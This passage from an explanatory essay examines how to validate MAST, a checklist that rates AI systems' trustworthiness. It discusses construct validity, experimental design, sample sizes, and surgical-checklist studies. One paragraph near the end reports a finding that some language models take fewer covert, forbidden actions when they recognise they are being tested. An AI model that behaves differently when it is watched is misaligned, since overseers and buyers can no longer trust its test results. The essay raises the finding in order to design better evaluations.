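MAST ratings, too, could measure either a system's trustworthiness or people's good opinion of it. If they measure trustworthiness, they should be higher for systems with lower error rates and fall when a system gets worse. If they measure good opinion, they should agree with other measures of opinion. Salehi and colleagues found that the ratings agree with trust questionnaires, but we would expect that in either case if people can judge systems reasonably well, so the finding doesn't show which one the ratings measure.

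Cronbach and Meehl write, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The evidence supports using a person's MAST rating to infer how much they trust the system, but not how often the system is wrong.

The measure researchers use to check a test may be no better than the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test for "compulsive rigidity" that agrees with a psychiatrist's ratings. In their example, the psychiatrist called one easy-going patient rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. The agreement shows that the test and the psychiatrist pick up something in common, but not that either measures rigidity correctly. Likewise, a checklist's agreement with trust questionnaires would not show that either correctly identifies trustworthy systems.

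MAST's defenders could reply that good instruments are often first tested against poor standards. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of heat. Thermometers then proved better than that feeling, because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature. MAST could improve on opinion in the same way, but only if its ratings tracked something, such as error rates, more closely than opinions do. Repeating the comparison with trust questionnaires wouldn't help. As Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

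### Seven tests and what would count as failing them

| Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Trained raters who examine the same systems disagree so much that the choice of rater decides which system wins |
| Coverage | A system can get full marks despite a kind of fault that its users consider serious |
| Difference from liking | Scores agree with how much raters like a system, or how easy they find it to use, at least as closely as with other measures of its quality |
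| Prediction | Systems with high scores later make as many errors and do as much harm as systems with low scores |
| Added value | Once a buyer knows a system's measured accuracy, the score doesn't improve the prediction |
| Resistance to coaching | Developers can raise the score without improving the system |
| Stability | The score stops predicting performance when the task changes, or stays the same after an update that makes the system worse |

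Until there is evidence that a test is valid, Cronbach and Meehl would let people use it for suggestions to confirm by other means, but not as the basis for a final decision.

**Agreement between raters.** Officers' MAST totals for Facewise varied so much that each version would need about six raters for the High-MAST version to get the higher average 95% of the time. If ratings varied as much for two products whose true totals differed by two points, a buyer would need about 45 raters per product to rank them correctly as often.

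Experts disagree even when they use a shared guide. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The team reviewed 46 of the benchmark papers twice, and the reviewers' average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a four-level scale like MAST's, that would mean two raters chose the same level about 64% of the time.

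Raters may agree perfectly on scores from a checklist that omits something important. To check its coverage, testers could collect known failures of similar systems, such as mistaking one sibling for another or making more errors after a change of camera, and identify which checklist item would have lowered each system's score. If no item would have done so, the checklist has a gap.

Bean and colleagues recommend defining the property first and then choosing items that represent all of it. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 27% relied at least partly on material that was easy to get. Their example is an exam that students take without calculators. Exam writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger numbers. MAST's creators also started with material they had on hand, a list of standards for written reports.

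**Difference from liking.** *Convergent validity* means that measures of the same property agree, and *discriminant validity* means that they can be distinguished from measures of other properties. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats these two requirements as the core of construct validity. For example, benchmarks of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly, but they should agree less closely with benchmarks of unrelated skills.

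For Facewise, MAST totals correlated at about 0.64 with people's general opinion of the system. Whether that is too high depends on how closely the totals match an independent measure of quality, such as accuracy. If the totals correlated at 0.8 with accuracy, the 0.64 might only mean that people tend to like good systems. If they correlated at 0.1 with accuracy, the checklist would mostly be measuring how much people like the system.

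A checklist score can predict harm but add nothing to what a buyer has already learned from testing the system. In a hypothetical study, researchers follow 80 systems and count incidents per 100,000 uses.

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate systems | 30 systems, 2 incidents each | 10 systems, 2 incidents each |
| Inaccurate systems | 10 systems, 8 incidents each | 30 systems, 8 incidents each |
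| Average for all systems | 3.5 incidents | 6.5 incidents |

Systems with high checklist scores have about half as many incidents, but only because more of them are accurate. Among equally accurate systems, the score doesn't help predict incidents, so a buyer who knows a system's accuracy can ignore its score.

A good checklist might well pass this test, because it can cover things an accuracy figure doesn't measure, such as whether staff can see where an answer came from or whether the developer will warn customers about a fault. If these things prevent incidents, accurate systems that score high on the checklist should have fewer incidents than those that score low.

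**Resistance to coaching.** Cronbach and Meehl discuss pupils coached for an intelligence test. A rise in their scores counts in the test's favour if the coaching also improves their schoolwork. Otherwise, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability.

Researchers could coach developers in the same way, by giving a team a finished system and two weeks to raise its score without changing the underlying model. The Facewise study came close to this. Extra features raised the MAST total while the face-matching algorithm stayed the same, so MAST does badly on this test if it is meant to measure accuracy at matching faces. It does somewhat better if it is meant to measure usefulness at the document desk, because the document checks help there.

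**Stability.** A checklist's success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another. Cronbach and Meehl describe a vocational interest questionnaire on which students with high engineering scores were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. This supported the engineering score but gave only a little reason to believe the art or management scores. Likewise, a checklist that predicted errors in face matching would still need testing on document summaries.

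Researchers can quickly test how updates affect checklist scores by making a system worse without changing its screens or documents, then asking new raters to score it. If the score doesn't fall, buyers can't use it to detect a faulty update.

### Accuracy tests need validating too

Several of these tests compare the checklist with measured performance, so they depend on performance having been measured well. Bean and colleagues found that AI researchers often skip the work this requires. They reviewed benchmarks from the proceedings of leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, examining how each benchmark's creators defined the property being measured, chose tasks, scored answers and drew conclusions.

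Nearly four-fifths of the papers defined the property they claimed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators intended. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so in most papers readers couldn't tell whether chance could explain one model's lead over another. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete tasks from real work.

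These papers predate the newest models and benchmarks, so current practice may be better, but the same faults could still mislead a buyer who tries to validate a checklist. Suppose a checklist score correlates strongly with results on a face-matching test that contains only clear studio photographs. The buyer still doesn't know whether the score predicts errors at a badly lit desk. Accuracy tests do have one advantage over checklists here, because anybody can see which photographs are in the test and replace them with better ones.

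### An experiment that separates better trust from more trust

In the MAST experiments, the High-MAST versions did not lead to significantly better work. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible reasons for a failed prediction, and all could apply here. MAST may not measure trustworthiness. The theory that trustworthy systems improve people's decisions may be wrong. Or the experiment may have been a poor test, as Salehi and colleagues suspect, in which case a better experiment is needed.

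A better experiment would independently vary the interface (minimal or rich in MAST features) and the system's actual accuracy (low or high), making four groups, or *cells*. At the passport desk, for instance, researchers could test one program that gets 65% of the pairs right and another that gets 90% right, each with both interfaces. They would assign officers to the cells at random.

The rich interface has to describe the program behind it truthfully. If both rich versions displayed the same accuracy figure from an old training set, the officers couldn't tell from it that one program was much worse.

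The table shows hypothetical average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The two rows for the rich interface are rival predictions.

| Interface | Low accuracy | High accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Rich, if it only inflates trust | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Rich, if it calibrates trust | 3.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

Officers with the minimal interface barely notice which program is better. If the rich interface only inflates trust, officers who use it trust both programs half a point more and are no better at telling them apart. If it calibrates trust, they trust the bad program less and the good one more.

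The evidence for calibration is the *interaction*, which is how much the effect of accuracy on trust depends on the interface:

interaction = (rich, high accuracy − rich, low accuracy) − (minimal, high accuracy − minimal, low accuracy)

This is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for the inflating interface and 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the calibrating one. But the inflating interface raises average trust from 4.3 to 4.8, while the calibrating one raises it only to 4.4, so a team that looked for the largest rise in trust would choose the wrong interface.

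### How many people the experiment needs

An interaction is harder to detect than a simple difference, because it combines the averages of four groups and each average has its own sampling error. The usual formula is:

people per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (interaction in standard deviations)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of the stated size.

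The difference in trust between the two versions of Facewise, 0.44 points or 0.39 standard deviations, is a reasonable size of interaction to look for. With an interaction that large, the rich interface would widen the gap in trust between a good and a bad program by as much as MAST features raised trust in Facewise. The formula gives 31.4 ÷ 0.152, or about 206 people per cell and 824 in all. Detecting a simple difference of the same size between two groups takes about 206 people in total.

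Salehi and colleagues tested 152 officers in 11 days at three airports. At that rate, testing 824 officers would take about 60 days. Detecting an interaction of 1.8 points, as in the table, would require only about 13 people per cell, but planning for such a large effect would be unwise.

A small experiment that found no interaction would prove little. But with 206 people per cell, the margin of error is about 0.3 points on the trust scale, so a result of zero would rule out any interaction larger than that. That result would count as a failure for a checklist whose supporters claim it makes trust much more accurate.

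Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each officer try both programs with the same interface. If officers' two trust scores have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs about 206 people in total. But using one program affects how an officer sees the next. For example, she may judge the bad program more harshly if she has just used the good one.

Officers should also report their trust before they see any MAST questions, since the feature descriptions beside those questions could change the trust they report. Researchers should record which answers the officers follow, because an interaction doesn't show that the level of trust is right.

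This experiment tests the features that earn a high score. To test the score itself, researchers could replace the rich interface with a certificate showing each program's total from independent raters. If the two programs got similar totals, the certificate could not help officers tell them apart.

### Following systems into use

Experiments last an hour or so, but buyers need to know what happens over months of ordinary work. A field study would score many systems before deployment, set the scores aside, and compare them a year later with the systems' error rates and incidents. This would test what Cronbach and Meehl call *predictive validity*, because the outcome is measured after the checklist is scored.

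The raters shouldn't know how a system has performed elsewhere, and the people who count errors shouldn't know its checklist score. Both groups should agree in advance on what counts as an incident. Researchers need to know how often people use each system, since a heavily used system can have more incidents than a rarely used one even if it is safer. To estimate error rates, they could check a random sample of each system's answers every month.

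The study needs many systems, because each system provides only one pair of checklist score and error rate, even if people use it 10,000 times. Researchers need about 29 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between scores and error rates, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. An agency is unlikely to find 85 face-matching programs that do the same job in similar conditions. It could add programs for other jobs, but a 5% error rate in summarising news is hard to compare with a 5% error rate in checking passports.

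Serious harms are often too rare for researchers to test quickly whether checklist scores predict them. Suppose low-scoring systems cause one serious incident per million uses and high-scoring systems cause half as many. If researchers follow 50 systems of each kind and each handles 100,000 cases a year, they should expect five incidents a year among the low-scoring systems and two or three among the high-scoring ones. Chance could easily produce that difference, and researchers would need about nine years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ordinary errors and near misses are more frequent, so researchers can learn from them sooner, but a system with few small errors may still be prone to a rare and serious one.

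Careful developers may record more of their incidents. If they also tend to get high scores, their systems could look more dangerous than those of developers who keep poor records. Checking a random sample of answers avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a fault.

If an agency buys only systems with high checklist scores, it never finds out how those with low scores would have performed. It can test some low-scoring systems on real cases, without showing staff their answers, and count the errors. This measures the systems' mistakes, but not how people would have responded to them.

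Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some language models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they recognised that they were being tested. Good test results may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use. This affects any checklist that gives points for test results, and any accuracy or safety test that researchers use to validate a checklist. Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by using real requests from past work, and they can compare the results with a sample of what the model did in ordinary use. The problem is much less of a concern for a simple face-matching program, which only compares the two photographs it receives.

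### A checklist that researchers tested on outcomes

Researchers have tested whether the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist reduces deaths and complications. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud in stages before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, the timing of antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles.

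The surgical safety checklist lists steps for people to follow and doesn't score a product, so it is only partly comparable to MAST. Studies of it still show how to test a checklist against outcomes, and how two such tests can disagree. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes at pilot hospitals before and after the checklist was introduced. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison for nearly every hospital that performs surgery in Ontario.

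| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Significant improvement? | Yes, in both | No, in neither |

The pilot results quickly affected policy. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide came to use the checklist or express interest in it. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it.

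The Ontario study was large enough to rule out the halving of deaths seen in the pilot, but not a modest benefit. Its data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. In the pilot's richer countries, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, though complications fell significantly.

One explanation is that the Ontario hospitals didn't really use the checklist. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody required formal team training. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklists were complete.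 But this comparison is unreliable because staff may skip items in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

The pilot may also have overstated the benefit. Each hospital had a local project leader and a full-time data collector, and the lead investigators visited every site. People often work more carefully when they know somebody is studying them (the *Hawthorne effect*). Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room didn't explain the improvement, but staff knew about the study even when no observer was there. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes over the same period could have affected the results.

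Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether staff carried out six of the safety steps, which gives some idea of how the checklist might have worked. At the hospital with the largest improvement, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. This fits earlier evidence that well-timed antibiotics prevent infections. At another hospital, staff carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, the Hawthorne effect or chance could explain that fall.

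Few of MAST's items have the kind of evidence that exists for antibiotics. Researchers could collect such evidence by testing one feature at a time, as Kokje and colleagues did with similarity ratings.

Random assignment would have made the surgical results easier to interpret. Haynes and colleagues didn't randomly assign the checklist to individual operating rooms because staff would have carried their new habits between rooms. Urbach and colleagues point out that researchers could randomly assign whole hospitals instead. A border agency could do the same with airports, with half choosing a face-matching program by its checklist score and measured accuracy, and the other half by accuracy alone. After a year, the agency would test all the airports with the same set of planted impostors and count how many got through.
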